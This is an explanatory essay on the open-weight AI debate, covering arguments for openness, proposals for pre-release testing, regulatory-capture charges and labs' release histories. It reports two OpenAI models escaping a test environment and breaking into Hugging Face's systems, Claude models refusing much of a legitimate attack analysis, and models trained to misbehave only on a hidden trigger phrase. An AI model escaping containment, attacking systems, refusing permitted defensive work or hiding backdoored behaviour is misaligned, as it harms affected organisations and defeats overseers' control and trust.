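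Running a model locally also has technical advantages. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search and rescue drone, which must respond without waiting for a distant data centre and keep working when the connection fails.

For some people, privacy is a matter of physical safety. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation gives the example of a dissident who needs help planning a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her prompts, a government can demand them, and a spy or dishonest employee can steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, her prompts stay there. Gladstein adds that closed models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people,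 although several of these services have free versions.

Gladstein's argument depends on the dissident having a model that is good enough for her work and can run on her own machine. He concedes that phone-sized models are too weak for the AI assistants that activists need and that local AI is still at an early stage. K3 won't fit on a laptop, and renting it from a host would again put her prompts on someone else's server. She would have to use a smaller model, roughly as capable as the frontier was a year ago if Epoch AI's estimate still holds. A model at that level can do a great deal of writing and translation.

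### Outside scrutiny and help for defenders

The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The developer loses control of the weights on release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety. Attackers can breach or misuse closed models, which can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If everyone relies on a few such models, one failure affects a great many people. Many more people can look for weaknesses in an open-weight model and develop safeguards.

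Zuckerberg's essay claims that open models are safer, which is a stronger claim than the case for openness needs. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) notes that he could have argued instead that the benefits outweigh the marginal risk. Zuckerberg's essay separates harm that nobody running the model intended from harm that someone uses the model to cause on purpose. Wide scrutiny clearly helps prevent the first kind. It helps less with the second, because a malicious user can leave a weakness unfixed. For intentional harm, Zuckerberg relied instead on the argument that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can run them on far more computing power than a criminal can.

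In the letter, the signatories apply this argument to cybersecurity. Attackers already use advanced AI, they argue, so defenders need comparably strong models to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. They had an example from that same month, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked Claude models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish it from hacking. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 actions, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

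A closed developer could fix part of this problem by giving vetted security teams a version of its model that refuses fewer requests, but the teams would still have to send the developer their confidential logs. The later section on cyberattacks discusses whether open weights help defenders more than attackers.

These replies work better against a ban than against narrower limits. A government could accept all of them and still require testing before release, or let defenders use a model for some months before its weights go public. The signatories ask for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", but a developer cannot take back released weights after the harm has occurred. The signatories also say nothing about biological weapons. Defenders can sometimes patch software within hours of finding a flaw, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, even with a capable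 model's help.

### Scientific research

Some research into how models work is impossible without their weights. Mira Murati of Thinking Machines said at Nvidia's March event that the large labs cannot do all the necessary study themselves. Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 added that progress is increasingly happening in a few closed labs, and most academics and non-profits are outside them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for safeguards for advanced open models, but also counts breakthrough research among the benefits.

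Researchers can run many experiments on small or old models, so the case for publishing the newest weights rests on research into abilities and failures that appear only in stronger models. Closed developers can let outside scientists study their models, but the developers then choose who gets access and on what terms.

### National independence

A country that has downloaded a model can keep using it no matter what the developer or its government later decides. The country still needs chips to run the model, and it depends on others for the next version unless it can train its own. The signatories apply the idea to the United States, promising "American sovereignty and prosperity", and warn that restrictions would drive innovation overseas.

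In his essay, Zuckerberg responded to the worry that open release helps China. He argued that China would obtain the best models anyway, since its spies are skilled, most technology companies are poorly protected, and the weights fit on a thumb drive. Closing the models, he said, would therefore mainly disadvantage the United States and its allies. His argument is weaker if labs can learn to protect their weights. It also applies only to states with capable spies, whereas publication gives the model to everyone.

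The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, which is awkward for the letter's argument. A week before the letter was published, President Xi Jinping called for openness and global cooperation at an AI conference in Shanghai, and Lichtenberg points out that both sides were claiming to stand for openness. The independence argument favours open weights from any country. A business in Brazil is just as independent using Kimi as it is using an American open-weight model, so the argument does little for American leadership unless American companies also publish models that people want to use.

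### Openness as a principle

Nearly all of the letter's arguments are about the benefits of open weights, which it says will make AI cheaper, safer and more widely useful. Other supporters value openness for its own sake. Nobel and colleagues trace this view to the free-software movement, which holds that users should be free to run, study, change and share their software.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has given both business and cultural reasons for releasing weights. In a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated, he said that closed source gives a company only a short-lived advantage over its competitors. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff, who accumulate know-how that rivals cannot download, so the company lost nothing by publishing. He added that engineers feel a sense of achievement when others follow their work. "Open-sourcing is more of a cultural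 behaviour than a business one," he said, in the version that UTS's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* quotes. By May 2026 he was also explaining to investors how open models can help a business, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*.

The two groups should respond differently to evidence of harm. Someone who supports open weights because they expect good results has reason to accept limits on a model whose release would probably do more harm than good. Someone who regards the freedom to run and modify software as a right will ask for a much stronger justification, as most people would before restricting what others may publish. Gladstein is somewhere in between, because he wants open weights as a means of protecting privacy and free expression but would not readily trade those rights for a general gain in safety.

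### How far the comparison with software goes

The signatories open their letter with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose methods produced much of the software that runs the internet. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) cites estimates that between 76% and 99% of commercial software codebases contain open-source components. Zuckerberg expected Llama to follow the path of Linux, the free operating system that displaced many closed versions of Unix.

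The comparison holds in two important ways. First, open-weight models provide a shared base. Nobel and colleagues found companies as different as Goldman Sachs, AT&T and DoorDash using Llama in 2024, and DeepSeek later built its small reasoning models on Llama and Qwen. Second, many people can review the models. Programmers say that with enough eyes all bugs are shallow, meaning that someone will spot the problem quickly. Researchers anywhere can likewise probe a downloaded model for dangerous or biased answers and publish what they find without the developer's permission.

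However, nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. A reviewer who finds a bug in Linux can point to the faulty line, and others can check both the diagnosis and the repair. A reviewer of K3 sees only numbers and mostly has to judge the model by its behaviour. The commentary from 虎嗅网 argues that the letter therefore moves from "transparent, so safe" to "testable, so safe", which is a weaker claim. A developer could train a model to misbehave only when it sees a certain phrase, and testers who don't know the phrase could easily miss the problem. Outsiders can also test closed models through an API, but having the weights lets them test without restrictions and examine the internal calculations, which researchers can so far interpret only in part.

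Even when reviewers find a flaw in a model, they may not be able to trace its cause. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". Outsiders can guess that the training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but they cannot check without seeing the data.

Open-source projects also improve by combining many people's work. Intel and AMD regularly send code for their chips to the Linux project, where maintainers can inspect each change and merge it for everyone. Weights have no comparable process, because nobody can reliably predict how a change to them will affect the rest of the model. Nobel and colleagues also argue that outsiders cannot take a model in a truly new direction without its training data, and so depend on the original developer for each new generation. The Chimera models, which combine R1 and V3, suggest that outsiders can do more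 than this implies, although they still started from weights that DeepSeek had paid to train.

The comparison is weakest on repairs, because releasing a corrected model does not replace the copies people already have. Much ordinary software has the same problem, and many computers run programs with known flaws for years. But people who run insecure software are usually putting themselves at risk, so they have a reason to install the fix. An attacker who can use a flawed model against a hospital's network will keep the old version, because the flaw harms the hospital rather than the attacker.

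## The case for limits on dangerous releases

Most people who want limits on open weights would leave the great majority of models alone. They are concerned with models above some level of capability, and they reason roughly as follows:

1. Some capabilities would let a small group cause mass harm, for instance by shutting down essential services or making a pandemic virus, and AI models have these capabilities or soon will.
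2. Publishing the weights removes the safeguards that depend on controlling access, such as monitoring and bans.
3. Nobody can recall the copies.
4. Publishing a dangerous model is therefore a permanent mistake, whereas a developer who holds back a safe one can still publish it later.
5. So above some level of capability, a developer should publish a model only after tests have shown that the risk is acceptable.

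### Facts and values in the argument

The first three steps are factual claims. The signatories of the open letter concede the third and much of the second, so the factual dispute is mostly about the first. The fourth step is true but incomplete, because waiting can also do lasting damage, for example if a hospital would have used the model to find a security flaw before an attacker did.

The last step depends on values as well as facts, and a rough calculation helps to separate them. Suppose that testing delays a release by *d* months and that the model would bring benefits worth *b* a month. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *q* the chance that the tests reveal the danger, and *H* the harm that holding the model back would then prevent. Leaving aside false alarms, testing is worthwhile if

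*p × q × H > d × b*

If *H* is a pandemic, even a small *p* justifies months of delay, which is why supporters of limits talk mostly about catastrophes. Evidence can narrow the estimates of *p*, *q* and *d*, but it can't show how many months of wider access are worth a given risk to life, or how much weight to give people's freedom to run whatever software they like.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would not give up the benefits of AI in return for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, but he would not accept the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, is more worried about who would hold the power to restrict it. He wrote that Anthropic's Dario Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while his own side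 considers it "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*).

### Amodei's post of 27 July 2026

In his reply to the open letter, posted on Anthropic's website, Amodei denies that the company ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. He also agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

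His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks this danger is the same whether or not the models are open, because the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

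His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems (aims or behaviour their developers did not intend). He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in these respects, for the reasons in steps two and three. He still sees no point in stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

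Amodei proposes three measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. He argues that China makes too few chips of its own to overtake American models without them.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch. He believes distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, though not past them.
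- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to undergo testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

The first two measures mainly address Amodei's first fear, which by his own account has little to do with open weights, so the case for limiting releases rests on the third measure. Amodei describes mandatory testing as close to a consensus, but that was optimistic. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House was then preparing a review process for advanced models that would be voluntary, at least formally. Sacks had just attacked the idea of federal agencies approving models in advance. Anthropic, by contrast, had proposed in June that the government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent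 safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

Amodei doubts the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He considers the opposite "at least as likely" and gives biology, which a later section covers, as his example. He does not say that open weights are too dangerous to publish, and he mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training that might make them safer. He wants tests to settle the question for each model.

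Limiting dangerous releases would require tests good enough to determine which models are too dangerous to release, and developers everywhere would have to take part. Amodei accepts that China would need to join. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI has supported testing for longer than its recent statements might suggest. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, was asking for views on open weights, and OpenAI (2024) replied that both open and closed releases had a place. It argued that developers of highly capable models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create should assess them for catastrophic risks, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. It also said cheaper models should be exempt,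 because testing could use up a substantial part of a small developer's budget.

OpenAI wanted tests of open-weight models to include versions that a malicious user might make by fine-tuning. If a model proved dangerous, the developer might warn operators of essential infrastructure or offer limited access through an API first. Security researchers do something similar when they give a software company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. OpenAI expected today's frontier capabilities to spread widely eventually, so on this view limiting release mainly gives people time to prepare.

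A threshold based on cost now looks badly chosen. DeepSeek V3 rivalled some of the best closed models but may have cost too little to reach such a threshold. Thresholds based on measured capability avoid this problem, but a developer can't know whether the rule applies until someone has measured the model's capabilities.

In July 2026, OpenAI's message in Washington was mostly about China. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quotes one of its executives warning of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, predicted that the Trump administration would decide "their best strategy" was to make Chinese models legally risky to use. According to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026), after Sacks asked whether he was promoting regulatory capture, Ball said he had not meant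 to endorse discouraging Chinese AI on weak grounds.

An OpenAI spokesperson was milder, telling Axios that "advances in Chinese open-weight models are not an argument against openness". The spokesperson said the country needed a national framework for evaluating new models quickly and managing their risks, but according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, the company had not explained how open weights would fit into it. OpenAI signed the open letter within days. This changed its tone more than its policy, since a company can oppose "premature restrictions" on open models, as the signatories do, and still support tests for the strongest ones.

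In October, Altman was clearer about which models he wants to restrict. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese summary of his Politico interview, reports that he supports limits and testing for frontier models but opposes licences for models one or two generations behind, even if some bad things happen as a result. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules also cover only frontier models.

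The two companies may still disagree about what happens as the frontier moves. Suppose a certain level of skill in biology is dangerous. Under Amodei's wording, "sufficiently capable" models have to pass a test, so a model that reaches that level will need testing however far behind the best closed model it is. Altman's threshold rises with each new generation, so the same model could become exempt without becoming any safer. Because open-weight models usually trail the frontier, many of them would be exempt. A rising threshold makes sense only if society adapts to each level of capability before open-weight models reach it.

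The companies have also differed over how strict the rules should be. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those provisions.

### Earlier, stricter and milder proposals

Researchers had made much of this argument before any open-weight model was close to the frontier. In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models likely to appear soon could be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They also asked what people wanted from openness and whether developers could provide it in other ways. For example, a lab could give outside researchers deeper access to a closed model, which would help scientists but would not give Gladstein's dissident any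 privacy.

David Evan Harris, who used to work at Meta, wanted much stricter rules. In a 2024 article for IEEE Spectrum, *Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous*, he called for a pause on new releases until developers could stop people from easily removing the safety features. Amodei's proposal would allow the release of a harmless model even if its refusal training could be removed in an afternoon. Harris's pause would block such a model, so it would have stopped many models that have since proved useful without causing any known catastrophe.

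AISI has taken a middle position, weighing the benefits of open weights for research and innovation against the fact that users can remove safeguards. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the United States make safer open-weight models a national priority, partly because China would otherwise dominate the field. This would give users a safer alternative, but an attacker could still choose a more dangerous one.

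### The charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money from closed models, so rules that restrict open ones could help them. Sacks calls this regulatory capture, meaning that established companies obtain rules that newer rivals cannot easily meet. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In March 2026 Sacks said that Anthropic wanted companies to seek Washington's permission before releasing models or selling AI chips abroad, though MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site, reports that he accepted its motives might be ideological. By August he was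 warning of "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices known for long queues.

In a reply that month, Amodei said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported apply only to cutting-edge models or exempt companies with low revenue or low training spending. He said he wanted rules that leave room for open weights while addressing their particular risks.

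Some of the evidence supports Sacks. Masnick (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic has released no open-weight models. Chip controls and action against distillation would also both hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Masnick sees those measures as a way to ban whatever makes open-weight models good. He also doubts that Moonshot could have distilled K3 from Claude Fable 5, which had been available only briefly.

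OpenAI's Ball made the more openly commercial argument that open weights would undermine the investment needed to reach the frontier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that customers who switch because the best model isn't worth its price are taking part in competition. That reply is convincing, and Ball's argument has no bearing on whether a model is dangerous.

Other evidence counts against the charge. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models even though he acknowledged that a ban would protect companies like his own. He did so under public pressure, but a company intent on removing cheap rivals could have kept quiet. The testing rules he supports would also apply to Anthropic, which knew how disruptive government intervention could be. Export controls had recently forced its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's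 lonely island*. The exemptions would also protect start-ups, if legislators keep them.

However, exemptions do not help an open-weight developer near the frontier. If an open and a closed model have the same dangerous skill, the closed developer can add classifiers and monitoring and may then pass the test. The open developer cannot rely on either, so the same rule could allow the closed release and block the open one. This would benefit closed labs even if nobody intended it. Whether the difference is fair depends on how well the closed model's safeguards stop attackers.

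Critics of regulation sometimes claim that rules would harm open models when the rules would not affect them. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi complains that opponents accused a bill of "killing open source" although it put expensive requirements on closed labs and none on open models. Thezvi had not yet read the bill, so this is weak evidence about its contents.

Kahn looks at other industries to test the charge that safety rules destroy competition. San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them, and he argues that regulation is not the main reason there are so few carmakers. This shows that competition can survive safety rules. But opening a restaurant costs much less than starting a frontier AI lab, and in a market with only a handful of competitors, losing even one would noticeably reduce competition.

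Defenders of open weights, including most of the letter's original signatories, have interests too. Gizmodo notes continuing questions about Sacks's AI investments, although he and his firm say they have sold large parts of them. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls the whole debate opportunistic. Motives cannot show whether a particular model would help someone make a weapon, but they are a good reason to have independent bodies run the tests.

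### What each side has to prove

OpenAI's 2024 submission gives an example of how marginal risk applies to the argument. Working with Microsoft, the company found state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and cut them off. OpenAI said it could not have done this if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware.

That is true, but it doesn't show that publishing GPT-4 would have caused much additional harm. These hackers already had skilled staff and good tools. When OpenAI announced the bans in February 2024, it said the hackers had used its models for tasks like translation, research and fixing code, and that GPT-4 gave only limited help beyond what other tools offered. Ordinary defences, such as software updates and network monitoring, would have worked as well as before. So the case supports the second step of the argument for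 limits, the loss of safeguards, but not the first.

The answer could change with a different attacker and a stronger model. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that can find flaws in a hospital's network and exploit them largely by itself, and the attacker is a criminal gang with little technical skill. The table lists what each side would have to show at each step of Kapoor and colleagues' procedure.

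| Step | To justify a limit | To justify release |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The gang could run the model, or find a host that would | The gang lacks the hardware, and hosts would refuse it |
| Existing risk | The gang could not do the same with weights already public | Existing open-weight models are about as useful to it |
| Existing defences | A closed model's safeguards would stop the gang | The gang would get around them, for example with new accounts |
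| Added risk | In realistic tests, unskilled people break into networks they could not enter before | The same tests show little difference |
| Ease of defence | Hospitals would fix their systems too slowly | Defenders with the same model would find and fix the flaws first |

Supporters of release also need to explain why giving defenders access some months before the weights go public would not protect hospitals just as well. But supporters of limits have to consider that other developers may release equally capable models during those months. If a rival did so after three months, a six-month delay would protect hospitals for only three. If the US government had held back Amazon's Ergo in December 2026, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model.

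## What labs have done with their commitments to openness

Most companies that defend open weights have had to choose between publishing a model and earning more from it. Their choices help show whether they value openness for its own sake or for what it brings them.

A company that publishes its models on principle should continue even when it has something to lose, such as revenue from a model people would pay for. If it follows its commercial interest instead, it should publish while it trails its rivals or earns its money elsewhere, and stop when it can sell access to a strong model. A company may also withhold a model because it fears misuse, but it should then be able to say which capabilities worry it, preferably before training a model that has them.

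It is hard to tell whether a company withholds the weights of its best model out of commercial interest or caution, because that model is usually both its most valuable and its most dangerous. The two motives become easier to tell apart when a newer model arrives, because the old one loses much of its commercial value but people can misuse it as easily as before unless defences have improved.

### Meta

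Meta made the most ambitious promise. In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from the following year, which would have meant openly releasing models at the frontier. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* also quotes his business reason, which was that Meta did not want to be locked into a competitor's closed system that could restrict what it built. He had already allowed for one exception in an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, when he said Meta would stop publishing if a model's abilities changed so much that release became irresponsible.

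On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns. Meta would therefore have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* reported. When asked on an earnings call that day whether his thinking had changed, he said it had not particularly, since Meta had never published everything, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* He also said that some models were becoming too big for most people to run, so sharing them might mainly help competitors. This commercial reason is hard to reconcile with his 2024 essay, in which he argued that publishing a model gave away little advantage.

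Meta then went sixteen months without a major open-weight language model.

| Date | Model | How Meta released it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Weights, under the Llama licence |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta's app and website, with an API preview for selected users |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Weights, under Apache 2.0 |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed, with no decision on the weights |
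| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Weights, under Meta's own licence |

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which announced the first Muse model, does not mention weights. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the limited preview made Muse Spark even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Zuckerberg promised on Threads that the Muse family would later include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

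Meta gave no safety reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. It reported that the model was within safe margins in every category of severe risk it measured, "given its deployment context". That context included guardrails around the model that helped prevent it from assisting with biological and chemical weapons, and these would not have come with a download.

Meta resumed open releases in August with Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse Spark. Willison welcomed its licence as an improvement on the "janky" ones Meta had used for Llama (*Introducing Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The same day, Zuckerberg published a long essay presenting American open models as the answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot (Fortune, 2026). Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in the "coming weeks" (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

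Meta kept its word in a little over nine weeks. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is the promised model. By then, Meta had two newer models. One was version 1.3, which Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, considered better than any Chinese model, as Constantin (2026) reported in September in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The other, Muse Wonder, came out three days before the open release. Meta announced that release in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), but in Amazon's December comparison the model came last of six open-weight models on all four tests shown earlier.

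When the weights came out, Wang said that under the new policy "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models". According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, he gave both safety and capabilities as reasons. "Capabilities" could refer to danger or to competitive value. Constantin contrasts this policy with a September podcast in which Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The contrast is a little unfair, since a company can release a model to the public without publishing its weights. The 2024 essay is a fairer comparison, and Wang's policy is plainly a change from it.

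Meta's business had also changed since 2024, when it sold no access to its models. By October 2026 it offered developers a Meta Model API and a programming product, Muse Code. Zuckerberg's August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, also describes a plan to let people pay for extra computing power through an auction. Free copies of Meta's best model would now undercut its own product.

Like the moving threshold that Altman favours, Wang's rule depends on how a model compares with newer ones, not on whether it has a dangerous capability. The rule is consistent with commercial interest, but it fits caution only if Meta uses the delay to make the model safer or to let defenders prepare. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training, so caution may have played some part.

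Constantin suggests that European law rewards this division between open and closed models. The EU's AI Act exempts free and open models from some documentation duties, unless they pose a systemic risk. However, Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open limits commercial use, and under the European Commission's guidelines, a model with such limits does not count as free and open. The exemption is therefore unlikely to explain its release, though it may help explain Glimmer's permissive licence.

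### OpenAI and Mistral

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit that would share its research widely. But a few weeks later Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, privately emailed the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during its legal dispute with Elon Musk.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, for example to mass-produce fake news. It staged the release, publishing smaller versions first and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution seems genuine, since GPT-2 had little commercial value. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3 only through an API. It said that sales would pay for its research, that few others could run such a large model, and that an API made it easier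 to respond to misuse. OpenAI published no other language model for almost six years after GPT-2, though it did publish other kinds of model, including Whisper, which transcribes speech.

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that open source was not its highest priority. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models that August. None of its three reasons for using an API had gone away, so competition explains the timing better than a change of principle does. Releasing gpt-oss also put little of OpenAI's revenue at risk, because the much stronger GPT-5 was about to come out.

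Mistral has alternated between open and closed releases. It made its name with open models in 2023, then offered its first flagship, Mistral Large, only as a hosted service in February 2024, when it also announced a partnership with Microsoft. It kept Mistral Medium 3 closed too, in May 2025, but released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 that December and the weights of Large 4 in October 2026. By then several Chinese labs were releasing stronger open-weight models, so Mistral had little to gain from keeping its weights private. It can still charge for adapting models and installing them on customers' machines.

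### Alibaba

Alibaba has published Qwen models since August 2023, in sizes for everything from phones to data centres. By September 2025 it counted more than 600 million downloads and 170,000 models that others had derived from them. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that Qwen has replaced Llama as the default for research on language models. But he was surprised to find that among the very largest open models, other developers' models were far more widely adopted than Qwen.

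In October 2026, Alibaba's chairman told an audience in Turin that open source was Europe's only route to independence, as Constantin reports. The following month, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. According to Bloomberg, the company claimed the model rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

This was less of a reversal than it seemed, because Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max in September of that year. The company has long published strong models and sold access to its strongest through its own cloud service. But this practice conflicts with the speech in Turin, because a European company that builds on Qwen4-Max depends on Alibaba for as long as it uses the model.

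Fear of misuse is a weak explanation here, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already downloadable when Qwen4-Max came out. Alibaba's commercial reason is much clearer.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai

DeepSeek provides the best evidence that a lab can release its models openly on principle. It published R1 and its training method when few models could match R1, and its licences have become looser as its models have improved. In the 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang said that DeepSeek would not switch to closed source because building a strong technical ecosystem came first.

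For a long time DeepSeek could afford to be open because a hedge fund paid for it. In March 2025 DeepSeek calculated that one day's traffic would bring in $562,027 if all of it were charged at R1's full price, compared with $87,072 for renting the chips. It said its actual income was far lower, partly because the app and website were free. Liang has been explaining the business case for openness to investors, who may be less patient about the gap between possible and actual income, so the commitment may soon become harder to keep.

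Moonshot and Z.ai kept their flagship models closed in 2024 and began to publish their best ones only in July 2025, after R1 had brought worldwide attention to DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese lab. Baidu, whose chief executive had argued that closed models were better, opened its Ernie 4.5 models that summer. All three companies seem to have followed a strategy that was working for DeepSeek.

They have since kept publishing weights, at some cost. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, and any other company that hosts them can take its customers. To limit the loss without closing the models, Moonshot kept each one to itself for less than two weeks before publishing the weights, and the K3 licence obliges larger hosts to negotiate. Z.ai has added a licence clause of its own and delayed one release, which a later section describes. Neither company appears to have named a commercial condition,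 such as a level of losses, that would make it stop publishing.

*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that economics alone determines the supply of open models. Lambert expected Chinese labs to have trouble raising money first, perhaps before the end of 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. He thinks they pay slightly more attention to benchmark scores than American closed labs do, because appearing to keep up helps them raise money and find users. K3.1 Pro shows no sign of a shortage of money, but on his timetable the effects might not appear until well into 2027. Lambert is a prominent supporter of open models, so he has little reason to exaggerate their problems.

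### How publishing a model can pay

A company can release a free model to lower the price of something its rivals sell. In 2024, about 98% of Meta's revenue came from advertising. Meta needed good models for its apps and would lose nothing if models became cheap, while OpenAI would lose a great deal. Time reported that the Llama releases had put financial pressure on Meta's competitors. A company has less reason to undercut its rivals this way once it sells models itself.

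Companies that sell chips or cloud services benefit for a different reason, because people who download a model still need something to run it on. Nvidia earned $115 billion of its $130 billion revenue from data-centre products in the year to January 2025. Giving away Nemotron costs it little in lost model sales and may help it sell more chips, so Nvidia's record doesn't show how it would behave if openness were expensive. The same is largely true of Amazon, which had offered its Nova models only as a hosted service since December 2024 and then published Ergo, optimised for its own chips. Amazon's cloud business also rents out Anthropic's closed models, so it earns money whichever kind customers prefer.

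Free models also attract developers, and the effect can last. According to Lambert, many organisations set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough. He adds that only the most successful models get tried, which gives labs a strong reason to release early and become well known. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* attributes a similar motive to Meta, which can use wide distribution to win developers and influence technical standards. Meta made Muse Spark Open easy to adapt with PyTorch, a programming tool it created and later handed to a foundation.

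Openness helps with recruitment too, as Liang has said of DeepSeek's engineers. No public figures show how much difference it makes.

Publishing weights also lets Chinese labs reach customers who would never send data to a server in China. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and Australia banned its products from government devices a few days later. Meanwhile, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their own clouds, which brought DeepSeek more users, though the revenue went to the cloud companies.

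Z.ai earned about 85% of its 2024 revenue by installing models on such customers' own systems, according to the prospectus for its Hong Kong share listing. But its total revenue that year was only 312 million yuan, or roughly $43 million, and it lost almost 3 billion yuan. Chinese start-ups that release open models have so far gained users more reliably than they have made profits.

### Written conditions for withholding weights

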